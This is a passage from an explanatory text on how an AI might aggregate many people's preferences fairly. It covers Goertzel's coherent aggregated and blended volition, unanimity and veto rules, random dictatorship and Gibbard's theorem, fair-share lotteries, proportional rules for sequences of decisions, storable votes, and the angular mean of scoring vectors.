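Yudkowsky's rule looks for agreement already present in people's extrapolated wishes. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010) proposed looking for a new position that many people could share. He began by objecting to extrapolation. Suppose Fred wants to marry Susie, and an AI works out that he would be disgusted by the idea if he understood his own motives. Yudkowsky's approach might leave the marriage out of Fred's extrapolated wishes. Goertzel thought that finding out for himself was part of what made Fred human, so his proposal starts from people's present goals and beliefs.

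In coherent aggregated volition, or CAV, the AI searches for a single set of goals and beliefs that does well on four counts:

- It is logically consistent.
- It is compact, meaning that a short description captures it.
- It is similar, on average, to the sets that people actually hold.
- Evidence supports its beliefs.

Goertzel left open how to weigh these criteria and which kind of average to use. The choice of average can determine how much a minority counts. Suppose people's goals lie on a line, with seventy people at 0 and thirty at 1, and the AI looks only for the point closest to them on average. With an ordinary average of distances, the best point is 0, because any move towards 1 is away from seventy people and towards only thirty. If the AI averages the squares of the distances, long distances count for more and the best point is 0.3. With higher and higher powers, it approaches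 0.5, halfway between the groups. All of these are versions of average similarity, and Goertzel suggested trying different powers. He saw the free choices as an advantage and expected CEV to need similar ones if anybody made it precise.

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) renamed the idea coherent blended volition, or CBV. They said that readers had mistaken CAV for an average of different views. The mistake was understandable, given the third criterion. A blend, in their sense, combines essential parts of several views into something new. Each person involved must agree that it keeps enough of what matters in their own view.

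Goertzel and Pitt also wanted people to do the blending themselves, with help from technology. They based this on a method that they reported had helped to end apartheid peacefully in South Africa. People with opposing views explore possible futures together in great detail, which builds trust and gives them concrete situations to discuss instead of slogans. An AI might moderate such discussions on a much larger scale, for example by summarising views and pointing out conflicts for the next round. Goertzel and Pitt thought this would be easier to build than software that extrapolates everybody's wishes, and they saw no strong reason to expect extrapolated wishes to converge.

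One clear advantage of blending is that people who talk to each other may find a new option, whereas the other rules all choose from a fixed list. In the 100-person example, they might find an option E worth 0.8 to everybody. A minority is also safer under CBV than under CAV, because it can object that a proposed blend leaves out something essential.

But this safeguard is itself a veto, and Goertzel and Pitt do not explain what happens if somebody refuses every blend. The seventy might say, for example, that only A preserves the essence of their view. Facilitating a discussion is also much easier with a manageable number of people than with billions, so success in South Africa does not show that the method would work on that scale.

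### When inaction leaves a minority unprotected

An AI that acts only when people agree may still leave them free to harm each other. Suppose a majority wants to persecute an unpopular group. The group's objections stop the AI from helping the majority, but the majority objects just as strongly to any attempt to protect the group. The AI therefore does nothing, and the majority can carry out the persecution itself.

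*The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, counts a failure to act together as a loss whenever acting would have brought benefits. Similarly, if an AI were powerful enough to prevent the persecution, choosing not to act would leave people to suffer it.

Defenders of the coherence rule have two replies. The first is that, under Yudkowsky's asymmetry, the AI needs less agreement to prevent something, and persecuting one group is a fairly narrow thing to rule out. The thirty might therefore be able to stop the seventy from acting, as well as stopping the AI. The second is that protection might follow from something everyone agrees on for other reasons, such as a general rule against violence, which people might all want for their own safety.

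Both replies help, but neither guarantees protection. The first depends on treating protection as preventing something, and the majority could describe the same act as imposing something on them. The second fails if the majority would prefer a rule that forbids violence except against people they dislike, which they might if they never expect to be targets themselves.

Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem either. If the AI needs very broad agreement, a small group that believes death is good for people could block a cure for ageing. If it needs less, 99 per cent of people might agree to kill the other 1 per cent. Treating "no" differently from "yes" could stop the killing without requiring unanimity for everything else, but the result again depends on how we describe the action. The same treatment can be described as curing ageing, which makes something new happen, or as preventing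 deaths from old age, which stops something bad. People could perhaps decide for themselves whether to take this treatment, but individual choice wouldn't protect a group that others want to persecute.

### Whether a veto favours the status quo

A veto is most useful to people who already like how things are. Tocqueville's aristocrats could have used one to keep their privileges, and slaveholders to prevent abolition. A veto is of little use to a persistent minority whose members are badly off now, because they need others to agree to a change.

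Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* gives the best-known analysis of what a veto costs. It compares how two kinds of cost change as more people must agree to a decision. The first is the cost that other people's decisions impose on you. The chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* argues that this cost falls to zero under unanimity, because you would not let others impose a cost you could prevent. The second is the cost of reaching a decision. One person deciding alone avoids almost all the haggling, so *The Costs of Decision-Making* concludes that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if only this cost mattered. A sensible group has to balance the two costs, and will often settle for less than unanimity.

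An AI working from extrapolated preferences could compare billions of wishes without anybody haggling, and nobody could pretend to object in the hope of getting a better deal. This would make one of the main practical arguments against unanimity much weaker. But making decisions easier would not help people whom the current arrangement harms, because those who benefit from it could still sincerely refuse to change it.

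According to the foreword to Econlib's edition of *The Calculus of Consent*, some of the first reviewers thought that the book's emphasis on unanimity would preserve the status quo. The foreword replies that the book inspired many studies of alternatives to ordinary majority voting, but this does not answer the objection. The Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* recounts that Murray Rothbard, a libertarian economist, also objected that unanimity supports the status quo "whatever the status quo happens to be". He also complained that Buchanan and Tullock often settled for near-unanimity, such as 80 per cent, which leaves the remaining fifth without the protection that unanimity promised. Yudkowsky's remark about 78 to 82 per cent is open to the same objection.

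A small change to the 100-person example shows how the status quo can matter. Suppose D is worth 0.7 to each type 1 person and everything else stays the same. If the group moved from D to C, each type 1 person would now lose 0.1 and each type 2 person would gain 0.6. If anyone who loses by a change can veto it, the seventy type 1 people will block C. They will also block B, but nobody can block A, because type 2 people get 0 from both A and D. The thirty type 2 people therefore get 0 whether the group moves to A or stays at D, even though they have the same veto as everyone else.

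A graded veto does better here. The seventy would lose only 0.1 each, and the coherence rule gives weak objections little weight. They would lose 7 in total while the thirty gained 18, so C could still go ahead. Extrapolation might also weaken some objections, because people often defend an arrangement without knowing what it does to others. But an aristocrat who understands that he will lose his estate under reform may still have a strong and clear objection.

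Giving everybody a full veto has another drawback. Liberty Fund (2015) points out that protecting individuals this way means forbidding every act in the protected area unless everyone allows it. If neighbours can veto anything that affects them, they may need each other's permission to plant a tree or cut one down.

Douglas Rae, who also gave the self-interested case for majority rule, goes further in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975) and argues that a universal right of consent is logically impossible. For example, if Ann wants to close a factory that pollutes her river and Ben wants to keep his job there, one of them must live with an outcome they did not consent to. If closing the factory requires agreement, Ben can keep it open by refusing, and if keeping it open requires agreement, Ann can close it by refusing.

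## Giving each view a chance in proportion to its support

Ann and Ben could toss a coin to decide whether the factory closes. Unlike a veto, which favors whoever gains from leaving things alone, a coin toss gives them equal chances. For a larger group, the simplest version is to draw one person at random and do what that person most wants, a rule economists call random dictatorship.

In the 100-person example, the draw has a 70 per cent chance of picking a type 1 person, who chooses A, and a 30 per cent chance of picking a type 2 person, who chooses B. Each type 1 person therefore has an expected utility of 0.70. Each type 2 person has 0.30, compared with 0 under majority rule or averaging.

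*Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) measures a group's power by the probability it can guarantee to an option of its choice. Under majority rule, 51 people out of 100 can guarantee their option a probability of 100 per cent, and the other 49 can guarantee theirs nothing. Under random dictatorship, the figures are 51 and 49 per cent. Some rules fall in between, such as drawing ballots until one option has two votes, which would give A a chance of just under 80 per cent in the earlier example.

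### Gibbard's theorem

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied all rules that take people's rankings and give each option a probability. He assumed that there are at least three options and that nobody ranks two options equal. He then asked which rules meet two conditions:

- Strategyproofness: nobody can ever raise their own expected utility by misreporting their ranking, whatever the others report.
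- Efficiency between options: an option has no chance of winning if everyone ranks some other option above it.

The only rules that meet both conditions are mixtures of dictatorships, in which each person has a fixed probability of being the dictator. Gibbard credited this result to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein. If the rule must also treat people alike, everyone has the same probability, and the rule is random dictatorship.

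The result follows from Gibbard's main theorem, that every strategyproof rule is a lottery over rules of two kinds. One kind uses only one person's ballot. The other can choose only between two fixed options. Efficiency excludes the two-option rules, because everybody might prefer some third option to both. Suppose that only Ann's ballot counts and she ranks x above y. If everyone else did too, efficiency would require that y have no chance. Since the other ballots make no difference, y has no chance whatever they contain. The same is true of every option except Ann's favourite, so she is a dictator.

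Drawing two options at random and holding a majority vote between them is strategyproof but fails the efficiency condition. In the 100-person example this happens to work rather well. A wins three of the six possible pairs, C wins two and B wins one, so type 1 people expect 0.70 and type 2 people about 0.37. But if the list also contained ten options that everybody hated, the vote would often be between two of them.

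Tolerating a little inefficiency doesn't move strategyproof rules far from random dictatorship. In *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, Brandt, Lederer and Romen proved that if a strategyproof rule for four options never gives unanimously rejected options more than a 5 per cent chance, it must amount to using some form of random dictatorship at least 80 per cent of the time.

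Gibbard listed drawing a ballot from a hat among his "unattractive" examples, and regarded all the rules his theorem allows as grossly defective. Brandt, Lederer and Romen are more positive, because giving everyone an equal chance is far fairer than an ordinary dictatorship.

### The missing compromise

The main defect of random dictatorship is that it depends only on people's favourites. In the example, C has no chance of being chosen, and would have none even if everyone valued it at 0.99. Some lotteries that include C are better for both groups.

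| Lottery | Expected utility, type 1 | Expected utility, type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A 70%, B 30% (random dictatorship) | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| A 25%, C 75% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| A 30%, C 70% | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| C for certain | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With A at 25 per cent and C at 75 per cent, a type 1 person expects 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70, the same as under random dictatorship. A type 2 person expects 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, which is 50 per cent more than under random dictatorship. This mix also maximises the Nash product. If A's chance rises to 30 per cent, both types expect more than under random dictatorship.

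Gibbard proved that if a rule is strategyproof, meaning nobody can gain by lying, and never selects a lottery when everybody would prefer another one, then it is an ordinary dictatorship, in which one fixed person gets their way every time.

People could gain by lying. Suppose the rule mixes A and C so that type 1 people get exactly the 0.70 they would expect from random dictatorship. If all seventy claimed that C was worth only 0.4 to them, the rule would have to raise A's chance to 50 per cent. Their true expected utility would then be 0.80, and the other thirty people's would fall back to 0.30.

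Random dictatorship avoids this by not using people's opinions of C. That loss of information may be acceptable when people fill in their own ballots, but an AI that worked out extrapolated preferences itself would have less reason to accept it.

### What counts as a fair share

Giving the thirty any chance requires a premise that averaging lacks. In *Fair mixing*, Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017) suggest the premise that each of n people owns 1/n of the decision. They apply it to approval-style preferences, where each person either likes or dislikes each option, and a person's utility is the probability of getting an option they like.

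An individual fair share is a probability of at least 1/n of getting an option you like, where n is the number of people. Choosing A for certain fails this test, because thirty people then have no chance of getting an option they like. But the test is weak, because in a choice between A and B, a 1 per cent chance of B would satisfy it for all thirty.

A group fair share depends on the group's size. If 30 per cent of people like exactly the same options, those options together must have at least a 30 per cent chance of winning. In *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences*, Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023) also cover groups whose members agree only partly. They require the options that at least one member likes to have a combined probability of at least the group's share of the population. They show that this is equivalent to dividing the probability equally among everyone and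 assigning each person's part only to options that person likes.

The 100-person example uses degrees of liking, but the same idea applies to expected utilities. The 70 type 1 people can claim an expected utility of 0.70, and the other 30 people can claim 0.30. A mix of A at 25 per cent and C at 75 per cent satisfies both claims, but C for certain doesn't, because it gives type 1 people only 0.60. Fair shares therefore protect the majority too, and may entitle it to more than an equal compromise would give.

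### Why no rule meets every condition

With approval-style preferences, a person may like several options equally, so drawing that person's name may not settle the choice. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no extension of random dictatorship to such ties is both strategyproof and efficient. Efficient here means that no other lottery over the options would be better for somebody and worse for nobody.

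The conflict remains even without random dictatorship. In 2005, Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong proved that no rule can treat all people equally and all options equally, be efficient and strategyproof, and guarantee individual fair shares. Their proof needed at least five people and seventeen options. In 2021, Brandl and his co-authors dropped the equal-treatment requirements and weakened the fair-share guarantee to any chance above zero. They proved that this weaker guarantee still conflicts with efficiency and strategyproofness when there are six people and four options. They found the proof with a computer, and it uses 386 sets of preferences.

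If the rule does have to treat people and options alike, five people are enough and the proof is short. Suppose five colleagues are choosing a day for a meeting, and like these days:

| Person | Days they like |
|---|---|
| Ann | Monday |
| Ben | Monday, Thursday |
| Cara | Monday, Wednesday |
| Dan | Tuesday, Wednesday |
| Eve | Monday, Tuesday |

1. Swapping Tuesday and Wednesday in the table would only swap Cara and Eve. A rule that treats people and days alike must therefore give Tuesday and Wednesday the same probability.
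2. Dan likes no other days, so this probability must be above zero. Since Wednesday has some chance, Eve cannot be certain of getting a day she likes.
3. Now Eve lies, and claims to like Tuesday and Thursday. Swapping Wednesday and Thursday would now only swap Ben with Cara and Dan with Eve, so those days must have the same probability.
4. If that probability were above zero, the rule could move Wednesday's share to Monday and Thursday's share to Tuesday. Ann would gain, and on the reported preferences nobody would lose. An efficient rule must therefore give Wednesday and Thursday no chance.
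5. The meeting is now certain to be on Monday or Tuesday, and Eve likes both. She has gained by lying.

The main rules escape the contradiction by giving up different things. Suppose that Eve was telling the truth in step 3, and really does like only Tuesday and Thursday. The rules would then give these probabilities:

| Rule | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: always choose the most popular day | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | A share for everyone |
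| Conditional utilitarian: each person spends a fifth on the most popular days they like | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% | Efficiency |
| Egalitarian: make the lowest utility as high as possible | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | Strategyproofness, and weight for numbers |
| Nash: maximise the product of utilities | 60% | 40% | 0 | 0 | Strategyproofness |

The conditional utilitarian rule wastes some probability on Wednesday and Thursday, since giving Monday 70 per cent and Tuesday 30 per cent would help Ann and hurt nobody. The egalitarian rule guarantees individual fair shares, but Aziz and colleagues point out that it treats a group of people with identical preferences like a single person. In a choice between A and B, it would give the thirty the same 50 per cent chance as the seventy.

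The Nash rule is the best of these if lying is not a serious problem. Aziz and colleagues prove that it is efficient and that no group can do better by pooling its members' shares and using them in a lottery of its own. They also show that the egalitarian rule can discourage lying if the organisers can exclude people from outcomes they claim to dislike. Eve would gain little by denying that she liked Monday if her colleagues then barred her from Monday's meeting. Nobody could exclude people in this way from the outcome of a decision about the whole human future.

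### Maximal lotteries

Using chance doesn't necessarily give a minority any power. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) discusses maximal lotteries, which Peter Fishburn proposed in 1984. They can be defined using a game in which two players each name an option, and the player whose option more people prefer scores the difference in votes. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for naming options at random that guarantees a player won't lose on average.

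In Condorcet's circle of x, y and z, a maximal lottery gives each option a one-third chance. But if one option beats all the others in majority votes, the lottery always picks it. So A is certain to win in the 100-person example, as it would be if 51 people favoured it and 49 favoured B. Maximal lotteries help when majority preferences contradict each other, but a persistent minority loses just as often as under ordinary majority rule.

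### Using chance to encourage consensus

*Some chance for consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2010) uses random dictatorship as a fallback. Each voter submits two ballots, one naming an option they would accept as a consensus and one naming their favourite. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, it wins. Otherwise, the winner is the option named on a randomly drawn favourite ballot.

In their example, six people favour A, four favour B, and all ten like C almost as much as their favourite. If a majority vote settled the matter whenever consensus failed, the six could refuse C and get A. With the random fallback, refusing C would lead to a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of B, so all ten would prefer C.

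Heitzig and Simmons prove that if some option is better than the random draw for somebody and worse for nobody, agreeing on such an option can be stable. No group can coordinate a departure from the agreement that benefits one member of the group without hurting another member. The proof assumes that people report their true favourites, which the rule gives them good reason to do.

This would work in the 100-person example if C were worth 0.8 to everyone. At 0.6 it fails, because the seventy prefer the 0.70 they expect from the draw. One solution would be to add to the ballot a lottery that gives A a 30 per cent chance and C a 70 per cent chance. Both groups prefer this lottery to random dictatorship, so they could agree on it.

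One stubborn person can still prevent full consensus, so Heitzig and Simmons also describe a version in which people pool their shares of the probability behind a compromise once it has enough support. If 99 people agreed on C and one refused, C could have a 99 per cent chance and the holdout's favourite 1 per cent, which gives the holdout a fair share without letting them block everyone else.

Majorities may not want to adopt such a rule. In an experiment by Heitzig and colleagues on dividing money, a sizable fraction of participants preferred a chance-based method over ordinary plurality voting, but those in the majority strongly preferred majority methods. This is better evidence of how hard it would be to introduce proportional lotteries than of whether they are fair.

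### When the group decides only once

People who lose the draw get no benefit from having had a fair chance of winning it. In the 100-person example, random dictatorship leads to A 70 per cent of the time, and the thirty then get the same outcome as under majority rule. The other 30 per cent of the time, the thirty get their favourite and the seventy get nothing.

Repetition makes this much less of a problem. With one draw, the thirty have a 70 per cent chance of losing. If the group held a separate draw for each of ten decisions, the chance that the thirty would lose all ten would be about 3 per cent (0.7^10). Heitzig and colleagues recommend their lotteries only for decisions that groups make often and that are not momentous. Aziz and colleagues similarly regard chance as second best in rare, high-stakes votes.

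Random dictatorship also gives every fanatic a chance to decide for everyone, and perhaps a threat to use in bargaining. Heitzig and Simmons suggest that a group could exclude options with very little support. But a 5 per cent threshold, for example, would exclude an option favoured by four harmless people as well as one favoured by four fanatics.

People would also have to be able to trust a draw that settled everything. Sewell (2025), in *A deterministic electoral system satisfying Arrow's four conditions in an easily approached limit*, notes that somebody who disliked the result might secretly discard it and draw again. He proposes that each voter supply a secret number with their ballot. A published formula would combine the numbers to pick the winning ballot, so anyone could check the result afterwards.

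Defenders of lotteries can reply that when A and B are the only options, choosing either outright treats the two sides unequally, because one gets everything and the other nothing. The overloaded longboat was such a case, and the judge favoured drawing lots even though the decision was irreversible. So irreversibility alone does not rule out a lottery. It may even strengthen the case for one, because the losers will not get another turn.

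This reply is much weaker when a compromise is available. C gives everyone 0.6 for certain, so it treats both sides equally and leaves nobody with nothing. The seventy can object that random dictatorship would give them an expected 0.70, but this counts against C only if they are entitled to 70 per cent of the decision. Someone who cares more about how people end up than about their chances beforehand has good reason to choose C. If the seventy are entitled to that share, the mix of A at 25 per cent and C at 75 per cent also gives them an expected 0.70, and it cuts the thirty's risk of getting nothing from 70 to 25 per cent.

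## Giving each view a share of many decisions

A group with many decisions to make can give each side a share of them without relying on luck. Suppose the hundred people face ten yes-or-no decisions, and the seventy and the thirty disagree on every one. Majority rule would give the seventy all ten. With a separate draw for each decision, the thirty would win three on average, but they might win none or six. A proportional rule would give them exactly three.

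### Counting each further win for less

The Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele proposed a suitable scoring system for elections in the 1890s. A person's first win counts 1, their second 1/2, their third 1/3, and so on. The group chooses the combination of outcomes with the highest total score. This is called harmonic scoring because the fractions form the harmonic series.

If the seventy win seven decisions, each of them scores 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/7, or about 2.59. Each of the thirty, with three wins, scores 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83. The total is 236.5, which is higher than for any other split:

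| Won by the seventy | Won by the thirty | Score from the seventy | Score from the thirty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 205.0 | 0 | 205.0 |
| 9 | 1 | 198.0 | 30.0 | 228.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 190.3 | 45.0 | 235.3 |
| 7 | 3 | 181.5 | 55.0 | 236.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 171.5 | 62.5 | 234.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 159.8 | 68.5 | 228.3 |

Taking away the seventy's eighth win lowers the total by 70/8 = 8.75, and giving that decision to the thirty as their third win adds 30/3 = 10. Moving one more decision would lower the total by 70/7 = 10 and add only 30/4 = 7.5.

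The result depends on these fractions. If every win counted 1, the seventy would get everything, as they do under averaging. If the values fell faster, to 1/4 for a second win and 1/9 for a third, the split would be 6 to 4. Harmonic scoring counts a tenth straight defeat as worse than a first, whether or not people feel that way.

Proportional shares lower total welfare. If each win is worth 1 to each winner, the total falls from 700 under majority rule to 70 × 7 + 30 × 3 = 580. Sharing out favourites also ignores any available compromise. Suppose the group could choose C from the earlier example, which is worth 0.6 to everyone. Choosing A three times and C seven times would give each type 1 person 7.2 and each type 2 person 4.2, compared with 7 and 3 from seven As and three Bs.

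### Justified representation and equal shares

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) studies sequences of decisions in which voters say which options they approve of each time. It adapts a standard from committee elections called justified representation. In its basic form, the standard applies to a group if it is big enough to deserve one decision and, for each decision, there is an option all its members approve. At least one member of the group must then approve at least one of the outcomes. With a hundred people and ten decisions, ten people are a big enough group.

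Larger groups can claim more under the stronger versions. If 30 per cent of voters agree in every round, at least 30 per cent of the decisions must be ones they approve. If they agree in only half of the rounds, they can claim half as much, which is 15 per cent, or three decisions out of twenty. Majority rule fails even the basic version, because the 30 per cent never win a decision.

The method of equal shares meets this standard by giving everyone the same budget. Suppose each of the hundred people starts with 10 tokens. Each decision costs 100 tokens, which the supporters of the winning option split equally. The option that costs each of its supporters the least wins, as long as they can afford it.

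1. On the first decision, the seventy would pay 100/70 = 1.43 tokens each, and the thirty would pay 100/30 = 3.33 each. The seventy win.
2. The same thing happens on the next six decisions. After seven wins, the seventy have spent all their tokens.
3. The thirty still have 10 tokens each, which is exactly enough to buy the last three decisions.

The split is again 7 to 3, but the thirty's wins all come at the end. A rule based on the work of the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén spreads those wins out. Supporters of each winning option again share its cost, but nobody has a fixed budget. For each decision, the rule chooses the option that keeps the highest total paid by any one person as low as possible. The thirty then win the third and sixth decisions, and tie for the ninth. If they lose the tie, they win the tenth.

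These rules need different amounts of information in advance. Harmonic scoring uses people's preferences about all ten decisions before settling any of them. Equal shares needs only the number of decisions, and Phragmén's rule doesn't need that. In experiments by Chandak and colleagues, all three distributed utility more equally across demographic groups than following a single model of everyone's preferences did.

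Very small minorities still get little. *Beyond Proportional Individual Guarantees for Binary Perpetual Voting* (2024) considers one person who disagrees with everybody else about everything. It works out a fair guarantee for her by imagining that she divides the decisions into as many bundles as there are people, and an opponent then chooses which bundle she gets to decide. She does best by making the bundles as equal as possible, so with m decisions and n people she is guaranteed m/n decisions, rounded down. One dissenter among a hundred people would be guaranteed one decision out of a hundred and none out of ten.

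### When some decisions matter more

That guarantee assumes that every decision matters equally, and the other rules also count wins without considering their importance. Harmonic scoring gives the same total whichever three of the ten decisions the thirty win. Under equal shares, if the group dealt with its most important business first, the thirty would get whatever remained. They could win three votes on street names and lose the one on whether they may practise their religion.

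One reply is that people can show which decisions matter most to them. Suppose each of the thirty cares five times as much about the first decision as about any other, and each of the seventy cares about all ten equally. Making the first decision one of the thirty's three raises the value of their share to each of them from 3 to 7, without making the seventy worse off. This works only if the two groups have different priorities, because if both care most about the same decision, one of them has to lose it.

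Storable votes, which the economist Alessandra Casella proposed in 2005, use this idea. Everyone gets one regular vote per decision, plus one or more bonus votes to add wherever they like. The side with more votes wins.

One bonus vote each would not help the thirty in the example. If they all used it on the same decision, they would have 60 votes against at least 70. With two bonus votes each, they could reach 90. If the seventy spread their 140 bonus votes evenly over the ten decisions, they would have 84 votes on that one, and the thirty would win it. But if the seventy also cared about that decision and used all their bonus votes on it, they would win 210 to 90.

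*Protecting Minorities in Large Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2010) describes what theory predicts for large elections in which each voter has one bonus vote. If one side is larger but both care equally strongly, everyone uses the bonus vote on the contest they expect to be closest, and the minority never wins, just as under majority rule. If the sides are about equal in size but one cares more, a minority candidate sometimes wins, and expected welfare usually rises. Storable votes therefore help a minority that has more at stake than the majority, but not one that always loses and cares only as much as the majority does.

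### The Columbia student elections

Casella and her co-authors tested the idea in spring 2006 by attaching a short survey to the ballots in student elections at two Columbia University schools, the School of General Studies and Columbia College. The survey covered three two-way contests in General Studies and four in the College. Students rated the importance of each contest from 1 to 10 and said where they would cast a single bonus vote. The researchers obtained 276 usable responses from General Studies (58 per cent of the students who voted) and 502 from the College (24 per cent).

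The bonus vote was hypothetical because the researchers were not allowed to change the real elections. It would not have changed any result among the students who answered. A minority had its best chance in the College's Academic Affairs contest, which Alidad won by 230 votes to Ehizoje's 195. Ehizoje's supporters cared more about the contest, rating it 6.1 on average against 4.9 for Alidad's supporters. They gave Ehizoje 38 bonus votes, while Alidad received 30 from his own supporters, but a lead of 8 bonus votes was too small to make up for a deficit of 35 regular votes.

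Two sets of elections are too few to show how often a bonus vote would matter, so the researchers simulated 10,000 elections for each school by drawing respondents at random, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once. They tried four assumptions about how students would use the bonus vote and counted how often the minority won at least one contest.

| How students use the bonus vote | General Studies | Columbia College |
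|---|---|---|
| As they said in the survey | 16% | 11% |
| According to a statistical model of their answers | 14% | 15% |
| On the contest they rated highest | 16% | 23% |
| The same, but never on the most one-sided contest | 15% | 29% |

To measure welfare, the researchers scaled each student's ratings to add up to 1, then added the ratings that students gave to the contests their candidates won. The results differed from those under majority rule only in simulations where a minority won a contest. In the College, welfare rose in 86 to 96 per cent of those simulations, depending on the assumption, and the results became more equal in 90 to 98 per cent. The minority in the Academic Affairs contest also tended to lose the other contests, so a win there helped students who were otherwise doing badly.

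In General Studies, where both sides felt about equally strongly, welfare rose in at most 72 per cent of the simulations with a minority win. The average change in welfare was slightly negative when students voted as they had said they would. Inequality hardly changed. Storable votes therefore reduced total welfare little or not at all, but they also changed few results. The minority won only contests closer than 56 to 44 among the respondents, and never those that split about 60 to 40, 65 to 35 and 73 to 27. The simulations are therefore weak evidence that one bonus vote would help thirty people against seventy.

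In *Democracy beyond majoritarianism*, Macías describes a version that might do more for persistent minorities. Each person has a stock of votes to use over a series of decisions, and only the winners give up the votes they cast. The group then shares those votes equally among everybody. People who keep losing therefore build up votes until they can win something. Macías supports this with simulations and says he has no theorems.

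He also points out that many political decisions depend on each other. If the seventy set the tax rate and the thirty set the level of spending, each group could get its way and the budget might still not add up. Sharing out decisions works best when they don't depend on each other.

Macías suggests that a group dividing money should average its members' preferred allocations. If a tenth of the members of a parliament want to give a charity 20 per cent of a fund and nobody else wants to give it anything, the average gives it 2 per cent. Each member then controls an equal share of the money. Averaging is proportional in this case, but not when people choose the weights in a scoring rule.

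### Averaging scoring rules

Some organisations choose one rule and apply it to thousands of cases. For example, a food charity might score each recipient organisation by multiplying its size and its distance by separate weights and adding the results. The charity then serves recipients in order of score. The list of weights is called a scoring vector.

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu and colleagues (2017) built a rule of this kind for self-driving cars. They used data from the Moral Machine, a website where people judged dilemmas in which a car must harm one of two groups. From 18 million comparisons by 1.3 million people, they estimated each person's scoring weights and then averaged the weights across people.

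To see what can go wrong, suppose that seventy people want the food charity to serve larger recipients first, thirty want it to serve smaller ones first, and nobody cares about distance. With the weight on size written first and the weight on distance second, the seventy have the vector (1, 0) and the thirty have (−1, 0). The arithmetic mean is

0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (−1, 0) = (0.4, 0).

A weight of 0.4 puts larger recipients first every time, just as a weight of 1 would, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes the scores but not their order. The charity therefore copies the majority's ranking instead of compromising, and the thirty agree with it on 0 per cent of pairs. With a split of 51 to 49, the weight would be 0.02 and the ranking would still be the same.

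Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, first identified this failure and showed that it also occurs in less extreme cases. They treated scoring vectors as arrows and used the angle between two vectors to measure how much their rankings differ, since only a vector's direction affects the ranking.

The angle between two scoring vectors determines the percentage of pairs on which they agree. The differences in size and distance between any two recipients can be drawn as an arrow from one to the other. A scoring vector favours the recipient at the arrow's head if the angle between the vector and the arrow is less than 90 degrees, and the other recipient if it is more than 90 degrees. Two scoring vectors that are a degrees apart disagree only when the arrow falls in one of two wedges, each a degrees wide. If all directions are equally likely, they disagree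 on 2a/360, or a/180, of pairs and agree on the remaining (180 − a)/180.

Under the arithmetic mean, the more the groups disagree, the less of its fair share the minority gets. With a 70 to 30 split and the groups' vectors at 90 degrees to each other, the mean lies about 23 degrees from the majority's vector, so the minority wins 23/90, or about 26 per cent, of the pairs on which the groups disagree. At 150 degrees it wins about 13 per cent, and at 180 degrees it wins none.

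Misreporting can make this worse. Suppose the seventy want (1, 0) and the thirty report (0, 1). If the seventy report about (0.90, −0.43) instead, the two groups' weights on distance cancel and the average points exactly where the seventy want. Feffer and colleagues proved that a majority can always do this, and that if neither group could gain by changing its report, the majority gets its way on every pair. An AI that worked out people's extrapolated preferences itself would avoid the misreporting, but averaging their true vectors would still give the minority less than its share.

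Taking the median of each weight separately gives people no reason to lie about their weights, but in this two-group setting the majority then always wins. Choosing one person's scoring vector at random would give each group influence in proportion to its size on average, but that single draw would decide every later case.

### The angular mean

In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose the angular mean as a fixed scoring vector that gives every group its share without a draw. The angular mean minimises the sum of squared angles between itself and people's own vectors, whereas the arithmetic mean points in the direction that minimises the sum of squared straight-line distances.

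When the vectors of the seventy and the thirty are opposed, they are 180 degrees apart. If the angular mean lies x degrees from the majority's vector, it lies 180 − x degrees from the minority's, so the quantity to minimise is

0.7x² + 0.3(180 − x)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1.4x = 0.6(180 − x), so x = 54. The angular mean lies 54 degrees from the majority's vector and 126 degrees from the minority's. By the earlier formula, the majority agrees with it on (180 − 54)/180 = 70 per cent of pairs, and the minority agrees on (180 − 126)/180 = 30 per cent.

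For the food charity, a vector 54 degrees from (1, 0) is about (0.59, 0.81), which gives distance more weight than size, although nobody cares about distance. The vector (0.59, −0.81) is equally good, so the calculation doesn't determine whether the charity favours distant or nearby recipients. Distance acts like a biased coin that sometimes reverses the order the majority wants. When the groups are not exactly opposed, the angular mean lies between their vectors and needs no outside feature. It is then 30 per cent of the way from the majority's vector to the minority's, so the minority wins 30 per cent of the disputed pairs, whatever the angle between the two vectors.

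The main theorem covers any number of groups and features. If a group with identical scoring vectors makes up a given fraction of the population, it agrees with the angular mean on at least that fraction of pairs, on average over many cases. The proof shows that the angle between the angular mean and a group's vector is at most 180 degrees times the rest of the population's share. For the seventy, this limit is 0.3 × 180 = 54 degrees. A vector beyond this limit could not be the angular mean, because moving it around the circle to the other side of the group's vector would lower the sum of squared angles.

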